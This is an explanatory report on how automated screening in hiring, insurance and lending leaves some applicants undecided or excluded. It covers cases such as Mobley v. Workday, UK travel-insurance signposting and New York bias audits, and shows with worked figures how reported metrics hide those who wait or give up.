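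Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If applicants had been rejected independently for each position, at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Among those who applied for ten, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, also well above the rate expected by chance.

Some of that excess probably reflects real differences between applicants, since a person poorly suited to one office job may be poorly suited to others. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so rejections were less likely to cluster. The comparison therefore cannot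 show how much of the clustering at pymetrics came from the shared software.

When pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 recommended each person. The difficulty was in reaching those models, and most people in the data had applied only once. In a simulation where people applied more widely, but only to jobs connected with those they had already tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

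Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people overall. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though a shared algorithm changes who those ten are. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that passing an initial screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job, which limits what the pymetrics figures can show about employment.

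This is a good answer to the claim that shared software causes unemployment, but it is less help to the accountant, who wants to know whether she will be among the ten every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance, so the same people need not lose out year after year. But a new certificate would not get her past a filter for employment gaps, because the gap would still be on her record. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a single algorithm may keep favouring familiar kinds of candidates and so learn less about uncertain ones.

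### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is now testing whether a software supplier can be liable for rejections of this kind. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

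Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco refused most of Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the case. Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the correct procedure.

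She also allowed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software can screen out people through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. New York's bias audits compare selection rates by race and sex, so they would not detect this kind of exclusion. If the claim succeeds, a rule that looks neutral, like the six-month filters in *Hidden Workers*, could make a software supplier liable for disability discrimination.

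Lin ruled on which claims can proceed. At this stage, a judge asks whether the law would support a claim if the allegations were true, so Lin has not decided whether Workday's software penalises gaps or discriminated against anyone. The plaintiffs still have to prove what the software did with their applications.

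## What happens to insurance applicants whose risk is unclear?

An insurer that cannot judge an applicant's risk has more options than an employer, who must either hire an applicant or not. The insurer can charge more, exclude a medical condition from the policy, postpone its decision, ask for more evidence or decline to quote a price.

Suppose a woman has found a lump and is waiting for a biopsy result when she applies for travel insurance. Nine in ten people in her position are healthy and cost the insurer an average of £50 each in claims, while the tenth costs £2,050. The insurer can't tell which group she is in, but it can work out the average cost, which is 0.9 × £50 + 0.1 × £2,050 = £250. It could charge her five times the ordinary price, before its own expenses, or sell her a £50 policy that excludes anything to do with the lump. It could also refuse to quote until she has the result,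 by which time she may have missed her holiday. If she can't afford the higher price, she goes without cover, as she would if the insurer had refused her, but the insurer records that it made her an offer.

Unclear risk is different from high risk. A man with well-documented heart failure may cost an insurer far more on average than an applicant whose risk is unclear, with much less doubt about the amount. Published figures on insurance rarely separate unclear risk from high risk.

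### Accelerated life underwriting

In underwriting, an insurer judges an applicant's risk and sets a price. For American life insurance, this traditionally involved a medical examination, blood tests and often a doctor's report. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer skips these for some applicants and relies on records it can obtain electronically. Gen Re's *From AU to Next Gen* describes a 2024 survey in which 82 per cent of life insurers had fully or partly introduced accelerated underwriting.

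Fixed limits on age and policy size usually determine who can enter the fast route. The insurer then collects data on those who qualify, such as application answers, prescription histories and driving records. According to Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, most programmes also use health records, medical claims or past laboratory results, though many consult health records and laboratory results only occasionally. InsuranceNewsNet's *Accelerated Underwriting Leaps Forward Since 2017* reports that the share of insurers relying on credit records had already risen from 18 per cent in 2017 to 49 per cent in 2019.

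Rules or a predictive model sort the applicants. Those whose records look clearly good get an offer without an examination. The rest go through full underwriting, which averaged 28 days in a survey by PartnerRe (2024). The insurer may then offer the standard price or a higher one, decline the application, or postpone the decision, for example until six months after an operation.

The slow route therefore mixes people in different positions. Some are over the age limit, even if their records are clear. Some have ambiguous records, such as a prescription for a drug that treats both anxiety and epilepsy. Others haven't seen a doctor for years, so the insurer has almost no information about their risk.

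### Who takes the slow route, and how many give up?

Gen Re's survey found that the share of applications eligible for accelerated underwriting has been rising every year. Eligible applicants can enter this faster route, but the insurer may still send them for an examination. Public figures on how many applicants finish on each route are hard to find, and figures broken down by health, race or income are even harder to find.

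The evidence on people who give up is no better. PartnerRe reports that between 60 and 98 per cent of accelerated policies, depending on the insurer, were "placed", meaning that the customer took them up. For full underwriting the range was 66 to 85 per cent. These rates do not show how many people a month's wait drives away, because PartnerRe calculated them only for policies that insurers had issued, which leaves out anyone who gave up while waiting.

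Mortgage Soup's *UnderwriteMe reports 90% instant acceptance for mental health life cover disclosures* gives British results from a company that sells underwriting software. The 90 per cent in the title compares with immediate decisions for 99 per cent of life insurance applications that disclosed asthma or back pain. If the two measures are equivalent, people who disclosed a mental health condition were about ten times as likely to miss out on an immediate offer. Tom Conner of Drewberry, a firm of insurance advisers, says in the same article that a referral can take "many months". He adds that some clients, without saying how many, lose interest in the meantime, and that returning to them with a higher price can be futile.

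Surveys of customers have a similar gap because they leave out people who ended up with no policy. Health & Protection reports a survey of people who had bought critical illness cover, which pays out on the diagnosis of a serious disease. Of those who felt they had compromised, 26 per cent said an insurer had declined them for some types of cover.

Exclusion probably explains only part of why so many people have no such insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that 58 per cent of people have no life, critical illness or income protection policy, and that 59 per cent of those people have never considered whether they need one. The FCA's interim report, *Market study into the distribution of pure protection products to retail customers* (2026), notes that people with complex medical needs have less choice, and that most of it comes from mutuals,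 which their members own. In *MS24/1.5* (2026), the FCA proposes to improve access through existing frameworks instead of broad new rules.

### Travel insurance with a medical condition

Britain has better evidence on travel insurance, largely from the Financial Conduct Authority's *Post implementation review of the travel insurance signposting rules* (2024). Some insurers first ask an applicant whether she has ever had a medical condition, while others ask only about recent years. If she reports one, she answers further questions, and a screening tool turns her answers into a score. Most insurers use a tool made by Verisk. About 95 per cent of its scores are 7 or lower, and about 2 per cent are above 10.

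The insurer typically multiplies a base price by the score, then adjusts for age, destination and length of trip. Many insurers also set a maximum price. One firm in the review would not sell any policy priced above £750, while another set its limit at £5,000, so an applicant refused by the first could still get a quote from the second.

In 2022 the British research charity Money and Mental Health asked 15 travel insurers to cover an invented customer who had experienced severe bipolar disorder (Money and Mental Health, 2026). Nine refused. The others quoted between 6 and 27 times what they would charge a customer with no mental health problem. A range that wide is hard to explain by the customer's risk alone, since the insurers were all quoting for the same person and most of the market uses the same screening tool. The charity says that newer tests, not yet published, give similar results,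 with large price jumps for people who take continuous medication for bipolar disorder or who went into hospital three to five years ago.

Since 2021, insurers have had to direct some of these customers to a directory of specialist firms, which the FCA calls signposting. Under FCA's *ICOBS 6A.4 Travel insurance and medical conditions*, the duty applies if, because of a medical condition, the insurer:

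- declines to quote;
- cancels a policy;
- offers a policy with an exclusion that the customer cannot remove;
- adds £200 or more to the price; or
- offers a policy without knowing how much the condition adds.

Under guidance attached to the rule, an insurer should consider two things before quoting a very high price: whether its screening has produced reliable information, and whether the price is just a way of showing that it doesn't want the customer. If the price is really a refusal, it may be fairer to refuse openly, explain why and give the customer the directory.

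### Does signposting work?

The FCA estimated that signposting led to 21,000 extra policies in the year to June 2023, fewer than the 32,600 it had predicted. It started with 312,000 visitors to the online directories. At one directory, clicks through to specialist firms equalled 51 per cent of visitors, which would mean about 159,000 clicks across all the directories. Five firms reported that between 6 and 21 per cent of these clicks led to a sale, and the FCA used their average of 13.4 per cent. The lowest firm's rate would give about 9,500 policies, and the highest about 33,000.

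Some of these customers would have bought a policy anyway, as the FCA acknowledges, and others may have returned later to buy one without appearing in the data. The review did not try to establish that the rule caused the sales. The figure has since been treated as more certain. *FCA reforms help 21,000 more travellers get cover* (Fox, 2026) reports that an FCA director told a House of Lords committee that signposting had produced "tangible" results. When the same committee asked the Association of British Insurers how it measures whether signposting works, the association's witness suggested asking the brokers' association (House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

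Survey evidence suggests that the directories help modestly. In 2022, among people who looked for cover for a serious condition, 13 per cent of those who did not know about the directories failed to find a suitable policy, compared with 7 per cent of those who did, though people who know about the directories may also be more determined shoppers. In a separate survey by the consumer group Which?, only about 21 per cent of directory users came through an insurer's referral. Most found the directory through an internet search, the press or someone they knew, so the directories themselves seem to matter more than insurers' referrals.

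Specialist firms estimated that they refuse only 1 to 5 per cent of people referred by the directories, but they charge a lot. For customers with scores above 10.99, the FCA's cut-off for serious conditions, the average price was £767 before tax, up from £500 three years earlier. Money and Mental Health adds that mainstream insurers outside the directories are sometimes cheaper for people with mental health problems, so a referral can lead them to a more expensive policy.

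Signposting works best for people whose risk is high but known, so the woman waiting for her biopsy result gains least from it. Specialists commonly give undiagnosed conditions as a reason for refusing applicants, and one of the two directories warns that it cannot help people awaiting a diagnosis of a serious condition.

In January 2026 the FCA doubled the price trigger from £100 to £200, because rising prices meant insurers were directing more people with mild conditions to specialists. That reason is fairly weak, since the FCA had found no significant harm from such referrals in its own review. Specialists' average prices had risen by 40 to 53 per cent between early 2020 and mid-2023, much less than the 100 per cent increase in the trigger. A customer charged £150 extra for her condition may now get no referral.

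### How regulators test for unequal treatment

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting*, a working group produced an educational report in 2022 and then guidance, which a committee adopted in August 2024, before the group disbanded. A draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance and Considerations* (2024), suggests what state regulators might consider, how they might review an insurer and what information they might request. Under this guidance, each state's regulators decide what an insurer has to show.

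The NAIC also planned to collect annual data on accelerated underwriting from insurers. InsuranceNewsNet's *‘Regrettable’: NAIC To Delay Accelerated Underwriting Reporting Until 2024* reports that regulators delayed this because they couldn't agree on a definition. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Advocate concerned that NAIC accelerated underwriting effort lacks teeth*, consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum complained that regulators had studied the subject for at least eight years to produce what they called a first step.

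Colorado went further in 2023, when its Division of Insurance drafted a numerical test in *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The test would apply to life insurers that use outside data such as credit histories. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, then compare approval rates, with the option of adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. If a minority group's rate differed from that of white applicants by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to find out which data were responsible. A similar test would compare prices.

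The draft recognises only two outcomes, "approved or denied". An invented example shows what this could miss:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 900 | 700 |
| Denied | 50 | 40 |
| Postponed or gave up | 50 | 260 |
| Approval rate among those approved or denied | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Approval rate among all who applied | 90% | 70% |

If the insurer tests only the approved and denied cases, it finds a gap of a tenth of a percentage point and the investigation ends there. The draft would require the insurer to report how many applications it left out and why, so a regulator could notice that 310 were missing. But it would not require the insurer to compare the missing cases by race. The price test covers only policies the insurer issued, so it leaves out anyone who saw a high quote and didn't buy. Neither test covers disability or health.

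Colorado has not put even this test into force. The life insurers' trade body presented its own version in June 2024, according to the law firm Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to correct racial discrimination detected through state tests that have yet to be set. Under the division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), life insurers did not have to describe any testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports but were expected to do so afterwards. The state reissued the bulletin in June 2026, and ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* says that the exemption now lasts until the state adopts a testing rule.

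### Does the cost to other customers justify a refusal?

Insurers' main defence is that accepting unknown risks at the standard price is unfair to everyone else. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 ordinary customers who cost £50 each and adds 100 people who are waiting for biopsy results and cost an average of £250. The average cost rises to about £68, and the ordinary customers pay the difference.

The other part of the argument is adverse selection, meaning that people who know they are likely to claim are keener to buy. If the insurer charges the 100 newcomers £250 each, it breaks even as long as they all buy. But if they already have their results and keep them secret, the 90 healthy ones have little reason to pay £250 for cover worth about £50 to them. The ten who are ill buy it, and the insurer loses £1,800 on each. Raising the price drives away any healthy customers who remain.

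This is a good reason to ask questions and to charge more, but a weaker reason to refuse the woman with the lump. She doesn't know her result either, so once she has told the insurer about the biopsy, she has no private information to exploit. A price of £250 plus expenses would cover the average cost of people like her. Excluding the lump from her cover would also protect the insurer, but it would leave her without the cover she may need most.

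Refusal makes more sense when learning more about the applicant would cost too much. A doctor's report, for example, could cost more than a two-week travel policy. A life insurer, by contrast, can justify a month of medical checks because the policy may last for decades. It also has more reason to postpone its decision, since it usually cannot raise the price if the applicant later turns out to be ill. A small insurer may also have reason to refuse if it could not absorb a few very large claims, even at a price that is right on average.

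Insurers already accept some unknown risks when they benefit from doing so. Accelerated underwriting accepts some people whose health risks a medical examination would have revealed, and the resulting rise in death claims is called mortality slippage. Insurance Business' *Life insurers widen accelerated underwriting* reports that about 66 per cent of insurers surveyed put it at between 6 and 15 per cent. At those rates, an insurer that would have expected 100 deaths with full underwriting expects 106 to 115, and presumably accepts the extra claims in return for faster sales and fewer examinations. The estimates concern applicants who looked healthy on paper, so they don't show what accepting people with worrying or missing records would cost.

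Risk accounts for only part of these high prices. Specialists charged customers with serious conditions £767, of which £421 went to the insurer for the risk and £346 to the firms that arranged and sold the policy. Those firms received £71 for customers with milder conditions. Serving people with complex needs requires longer calls and better-trained staff, but the FCA doubted that commissions set as an uncapped percentage of the price would always be fair value.

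British equality law also requires an insurer that refuses a disabled person to act reasonably and to base its assessment on relevant information from a reliable source, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Insurance*. This is harder when the insurer is refusing because it lacks information. Claims records can't supply the missing information, because an insurer that always turns away people awaiting a biopsy never learns how many of them would have claimed.

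## How do performance figures hide the people left undecided?

Colorado's draft test for life insurers could miss a large gap between groups because it would compare only approved and denied applications. Lenders and employers can make the same mistake when they judge their own systems. Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. The lender's model decides 810 cases in group A and 40 in group B, leaving 10% of group A and 60% of group B undecided.

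| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the model | 486 | 24 | 510 |
| Declined by the model | 324 | 16 | 340 |
| Undecided | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The model is right in 95 per cent of the cases it decides in each group, and it approves 60 per cent of decided cases in both. The lender correctly reports an accuracy of 95 per cent, an automation rate of 85 per cent and an impact ratio of 1.0. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

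But if no undecided applicant ever gets a loan, the lender approves 54 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B, and the impact ratio is 0.44. The number of approvals is the same as before, and only the number of people the lender divides by has changed.

| Figure | Calculation | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: 95% | Correct decisions ÷ 850 | Decided applicants |
| Automation: 85% | 850 ÷ 1,000 | All applicants, both groups combined |
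| Approval: 60% and 60% | 486 ÷ 810 and 24 ÷ 40 | Decided applicants in each group |
| Approval: 54% and 24% | 486 ÷ 900 and 24 ÷ 100 | All applicants in each group |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use in employment, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York employers, describes such a ratio as a reason to investigate and the rule as only a convention. If the 1,000 people were applying for jobs, the employer would pass easily by counting only decided cases and fail badly by counting all applicants.

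The true ratio depends on how staff decide the applications the model leaves undecided. If they approve a share f of these in each group, the final approval rates are 0.54 + 0.1f for group A and 0.24 + 0.6f for group B. The ratio reaches 0.8 when f is about 37 per cent, and 1.0 when it is 60 per cent. The lender's reported ratio is therefore right only if staff approve the same share of undecided applicants as the model approves among those it decides, and readers cannot tell from the lender's three figures whether they do.

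### What the common measures leave out

Selective accuracy leaves undecided applicants out of the calculation. The model makes a correct decision for 85.5 per cent of all applicants in group A and 38 per cent of all applicants in group B. The 95 per cent figure may also be based on fewer people than it seems, because a lender normally learns only whether the 510 people it approved repay.

The automation rate does count undecided applicants, but it averages over groups of very different sizes. If the model stopped deciding cases in group B altogether, the overall rate would fall only from 85 to 81 per cent, which a manager might attribute to an unusual month.

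A lender can raise its approval rate among decided cases without approving any more people. Suppose it refers to staff eight of the 16 people in group B whom the model now declines. The model then approves 24 of 32 decided cases, or 75 per cent, and group B appears to do better than group A. If staff later decline all eight, the change has only delayed their refusals.

Employers that rank applicants may measure precision at the top of the list, the share of the highest-ranked people who prove suitable. Suppose 200 people apply for ten interview places, and 50 of them could do the job well, including ten with unusual CVs. If nine of the ten interviewees are suitable, precision is 90 per cent, whether or not any of them has an unusual CV. A better check would be the share of suitable applicants in each group who get an interview, but the employer can't calculate it because it never finds out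 how the other 190 would have done.

Average time to a decision can improve when applicants give up. Suppose the model's 850 decisions are immediate and staff take an average of 20 days to decide each referred case. If all 150 undecided applicants wait, the overall average is three days. If 48 of them give up, the lender has only 952 decisions to average, and the figure falls to 2.1 days. The median is zero in both cases, however long staff take, because most decisions are immediate.

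### Withdrawn and incomplete applications

American mortgage data show how many applications end without an approval or a denial. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report the result of each application as a code. Code 1 means that the lender made the loan, 2 that the applicant turned down an approved loan, 3 that the lender denied the application, 4 that the applicant withdrew, and 5 that the lender closed the file as incomplete. (Three further codes cover purchased loans and requests for preapproval.)

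Most analyses of unequal treatment compare loans made (code 1) with applications denied (code 3). If all 60 undecided applicants in group B withdraw or fail to complete their files, such an analysis includes only the group's 24 loans and 16 denials, so the approval rate is again 60 per cent.

These endings are common. About 2 million of the 10.3 million applications in the 2018 data were withdrawn or incomplete, according to CFPB figures cited by MReport, a mortgage trade magazine. The same problem can be recorded under different codes. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, a lender denies an incomplete application if nobody has withdrawn or closed it by the time a decision is due. Incomplete applications accounted for 21.2 per cent of the denials studied. An applicant who can't find a payslip could therefore end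 up under code 3, 4 or 5, depending on when she gives up and when the lender closes the file.

Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, studied more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They used a statistical model to compare Black and white borrowers while allowing for differences in applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods.

| How the application ended | Black borrowers compared with white borrowers |
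|---|---|
| Incomplete | 41% more likely |
| Withdrawn | 13% more likely |
| Denied | 78% more likely |
| Approved loan turned down | 25% more likely |

Denial had the largest gap, but a study of denials alone would have missed the other three gaps. Black borrowers' overall odds of failing to get a loan were 61 per cent higher than white borrowers'. The other percentages probably refer to odds too, since the method compares odds, so the percentage differences in probability would be somewhat smaller. For example, if lenders denied 10 per cent of white applicants, 78 per cent higher odds would mean denying about 16.5 per cent of Black applicants.

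Some of these gaps may come from financial differences that the researchers could not fully measure. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, used confidential application data and found that observable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials. The remaining gap was one to two percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. That finding is about denials and does not explain why Black borrowers' files were more often incomplete.

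The mortgage codes also don't show whether software gave an uncertain result for an applicant. People withdraw because a house sale falls through, another lender offers a better rate, or they are tired of sending documents. Meehan and Park found two patterns that make paperwork and service plausible causes. Among Black borrowers, loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration had lower odds of ending as incomplete files, and Black applicants were more likely to withdraw when the lender was small. To find out how much model uncertainty contributes, a lender would have to record which applications its software referred and track their outcomes.

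### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires some employers to publish figures of this kind. It covers automated tools that score applicants or help choose who moves forward. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to fix a tool that does badly.

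Under *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor excludes people whose sex or race is unknown from the ratios but must state how many there are. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the 2 per cent rule leaves out some of the groups most exposed to bias. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software. According to their census figures, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up well under 1 per cent of New Yorkers, and people of two or more races about 3.4 per cent. The men and women in this last group each fall below 2 per cent, so an auditor might report on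 them together but not separately. The rule does less damage than this suggests, because the auditor must still publish each excluded category's selection rate and number of applicants, from which a reader can work out the ratio. For very small groups, though, a few decisions can change that ratio completely.

Leaving out people of unknown race matters more. In the city's worked example, an invented tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. According to a note, the calculations exclude 250 people of unknown sex or race. If just 22 of them were Black and the tool had selected none of those 22, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

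Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), measured how much such gaps could matter. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software suppliers and auditors. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and combined the results in one dataset. Of these audits, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the people with missing details far outnumbered the rest.

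To see how far the missing people could change a group's result, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all of them belonged to that group. The selection rate is lowest if the tool selected none of them and highest if it selected them all:

**selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)**

In the city's example, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 170/640 (27 per cent) to 420/640 (66 per cent). Dividing by the white rate gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. An auditor could narrow this range by publishing the selection rate among people of unknown race, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool had selected 110 of the 250 people of unknown race, the ratio would be between 0.62 and 1.08.

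Across the real audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This test is deliberately extreme, since the missing people cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent, but they doubt this assumption too. Meehan and Park's mortgage data support that doubt, since people who did not state their race were also at higher risk of leaving without a loan.

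The two percentages show that many audits cannot support the reassuring conclusions that employers and suppliers draw from them, but they do not estimate how many tools discriminate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic details were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Many audits still reported unfavourable figures, with 53 per cent containing at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

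### Tests at the wrong cut-off

For tools that give scores, the audits can also miss the effects of uncertainty, because the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever score the employer requires. In the earlier admissions example with discounted marks, half of the home applicants and half of the foreign applicants are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. At a cut-off of 1, the ratio is 0.27 (3.6 per cent divided by 13.2 per cent).

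Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores. They also found that readers may learn little about an employer from the audit it posted. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of real hiring records. Some auditors had produced the scores with a random-number generator.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Employers also have a reason to withhold embarrassing results, so the published ratios may look better than the ratios for all tools in use.

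Missing demographic data and model abstention are different problems. A woman who leaves the race question blank may still get a confident score and a job offer, while the model may abstain on a man who answered every question. Both can be left out of the denominator, but the audit rules require a count only of people whose sex or race is unknown. The city's example for selection tools divides by the number of applicants, so people the tool could not assess should count as not selected, if the supplier kept them in the data. With a scoring tool, they have no score to compare with the median.

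The federal rules related to these audits are also changing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, plans to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the annual workforce reports whose race and sex categories the New York audits use. Neither change would repeal the federal law that lets applicants challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages a group without good reason, but employers would lose the agency's standard method for defending a challenged practice.

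### Checking whether the uncertainty is real

Reporting how often the model abstains on each group would reveal a gap between groups, but not whether the model's uncertainty was justified or the institution was claiming uncertainty to hide discrimination. The calibration check mentioned earlier can help distinguish the two, and *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside auditor could run one.

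The auditor needs a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes that includes people like those the model leaves undecided. The auditor runs the model on these cases, groups the predictions by confidence, and counts how many in each group are correct. Suppose the model is about 60 per cent confident in its predictions for 200 market traders. If the uncertainty is real, about 120 of the predictions should be right. If 180 are right, the model's confidence is about 30 percentage points too low.

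An average over the whole dataset could hide this. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. If the 200 traders, whose gap is 0.30, are in a dataset of 10,000 and the model is perfectly calibrated for everyone else, the overall error is only 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The auditor therefore has to examine the traders separately. Calibration is still hard to judge in very small groups, since a model that is correctly calibrated at 60 per cent confidence will be right about five people in a row 8 per cent of the time.

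An institution might refuse to hand over its model, or give the auditor a different model from the one it uses. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The institution can prove that the confidence scores came from its deployed model and that the calibration error is within the auditor's limit, while keeping the model secret.

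A model built in good faith but badly can also be underconfident, so a failed check doesn't prove bad intent. A model can also pass when its uncertainty is real but could have been reduced by records the lender never asked for. A lender that has always turned away a certain kind of applicant may have no outcomes for them to include in the reference dataset.

### A minimum report

To show what happens to undecided applicants, an institution needs to report at least five things for each group: coverage, fallback outcomes, waiting time, abandonment and final approval per applicant. Gerchick and colleagues' recommendations for better audits address missing data and realistic cut-offs, but not waiting or abandonment. Suppose the lender in the opening example follows its 150 undecided applicants until each has an answer or gives up.

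| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group coverage | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Undecided, later approved | 45 of 90 (50%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Undecided, later declined | 27 of 90 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Undecided, gave up | 18 of 90 (20%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Undecided, answered within 14 days | 40 of 90 (44%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Final approval per applicant | 531 of 900 (59%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

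The final impact ratio is 0.61, compared with the 1.0 the lender first reported. The table suggests that abandonment is part of the cause. Staff decline the same share of undecided applicants in both groups, but people in group B wait longer and are more likely to give up. If staff had approved those who gave up at the same rate as those in their group who stayed, the final approval rates would have been about 60 and 48 per cent. On that assumption, abandonment accounts for roughly half of the gap.

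The waiting-time row includes applicants who gave up, so the lender cannot improve its figure by driving people to drop out. Printing the counts beside the percentages lets readers see when a group is too small to support a firm conclusion. People whose race or sex is unknown need a separate column.

The lender should also record why each person's case was left undecided, whether because the model was unsure, a fixed rule sent the file to staff, or there was no usable record. Lowering the confidence threshold would give an immediate answer to more of the people the model is unsure about, but it would not help a migrant with no credit file. The table should also count applicants whom a fixed rule rejects outright as refusals, even if the model never scored them.

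## Can objectives and thresholds be changed to count the cost of exclusion?

The lender in the last example left 60 of group B's 100 applicants undecided, and 30 of them gave up. Chow's rule, which abstains when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a referral, d, gives those 30 people no weight. The simplest repair is to add a second cost, c, for what an applicant loses by being undecided:

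**abstain when 1 − m > d + c**

As before, a wrong decision costs 1. With d = 0.2 and no applicant cost (c = 0), the uncertain region covers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. If c is 0.1, it shrinks to 0.3–0.7. If c is 0.3 or more, d + c is at least 0.5 and the region disappears.

If the model decided all 60 undecided people with 70 per cent accuracy, it would make 18 mistakes, or 0.3 per person. If d, the lender's cost of a referral, is zero, deciding them is worthwhile only if c, the cost to each applicant of being undecided, exceeds 0.3 of an error. If d is 0.2, c needs to exceed only 0.1. Both thresholds assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers get one case in ten wrong, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and zero.

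Adding c can backfire in lending, because a quicker decision is often a refusal. In the earlier example with unequal costs, a bad loan cost the lender 5, a lost customer 1 and a referral 0.2. The table adds the applicant's losses one at a time.

| Costs counted | Decline below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's only | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Plus 0.3 for an applicant left undecided | 0.50 | 0.90 |
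| Plus 4 for an applicant wrongly refused | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the lender approves a few more people but also refuses everyone between 0.2 and 0.5, whom it previously sent to staff for review. Once it also counts what good borrowers lose when refused, those people go back to review. An institution that counts the harm of waiting therefore has to count the harm of wrongful refusal too.

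### How could anyone measure c?

Abandonment gives a rough estimate of c. Half of group B's undecided applicants gave up. If 60 per cent of them would have repaid, and losing an applicant who would have repaid is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the expected loss from abandonment alone is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 per undecided applicant. In group A, where a fifth gave up, the same calculation gives 0.12. The difference comes from the fallback, where people in group B waited longer. Answering them as quickly as group A might reduce their c to 0.12 without any change to the model.

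This method misses people who waited and lost something anyway, such as a flat. A lender could instead look at how much applicants pay to avoid waiting. If a woman takes an instant loan elsewhere that costs her £150 more, and a wrongful refusal would have cost her £500, then waiting was at least 0.3 times as bad for her as a wrongful refusal. But few applicants have such a choice, and the poorest may value speed highly but be unable to pay for it.

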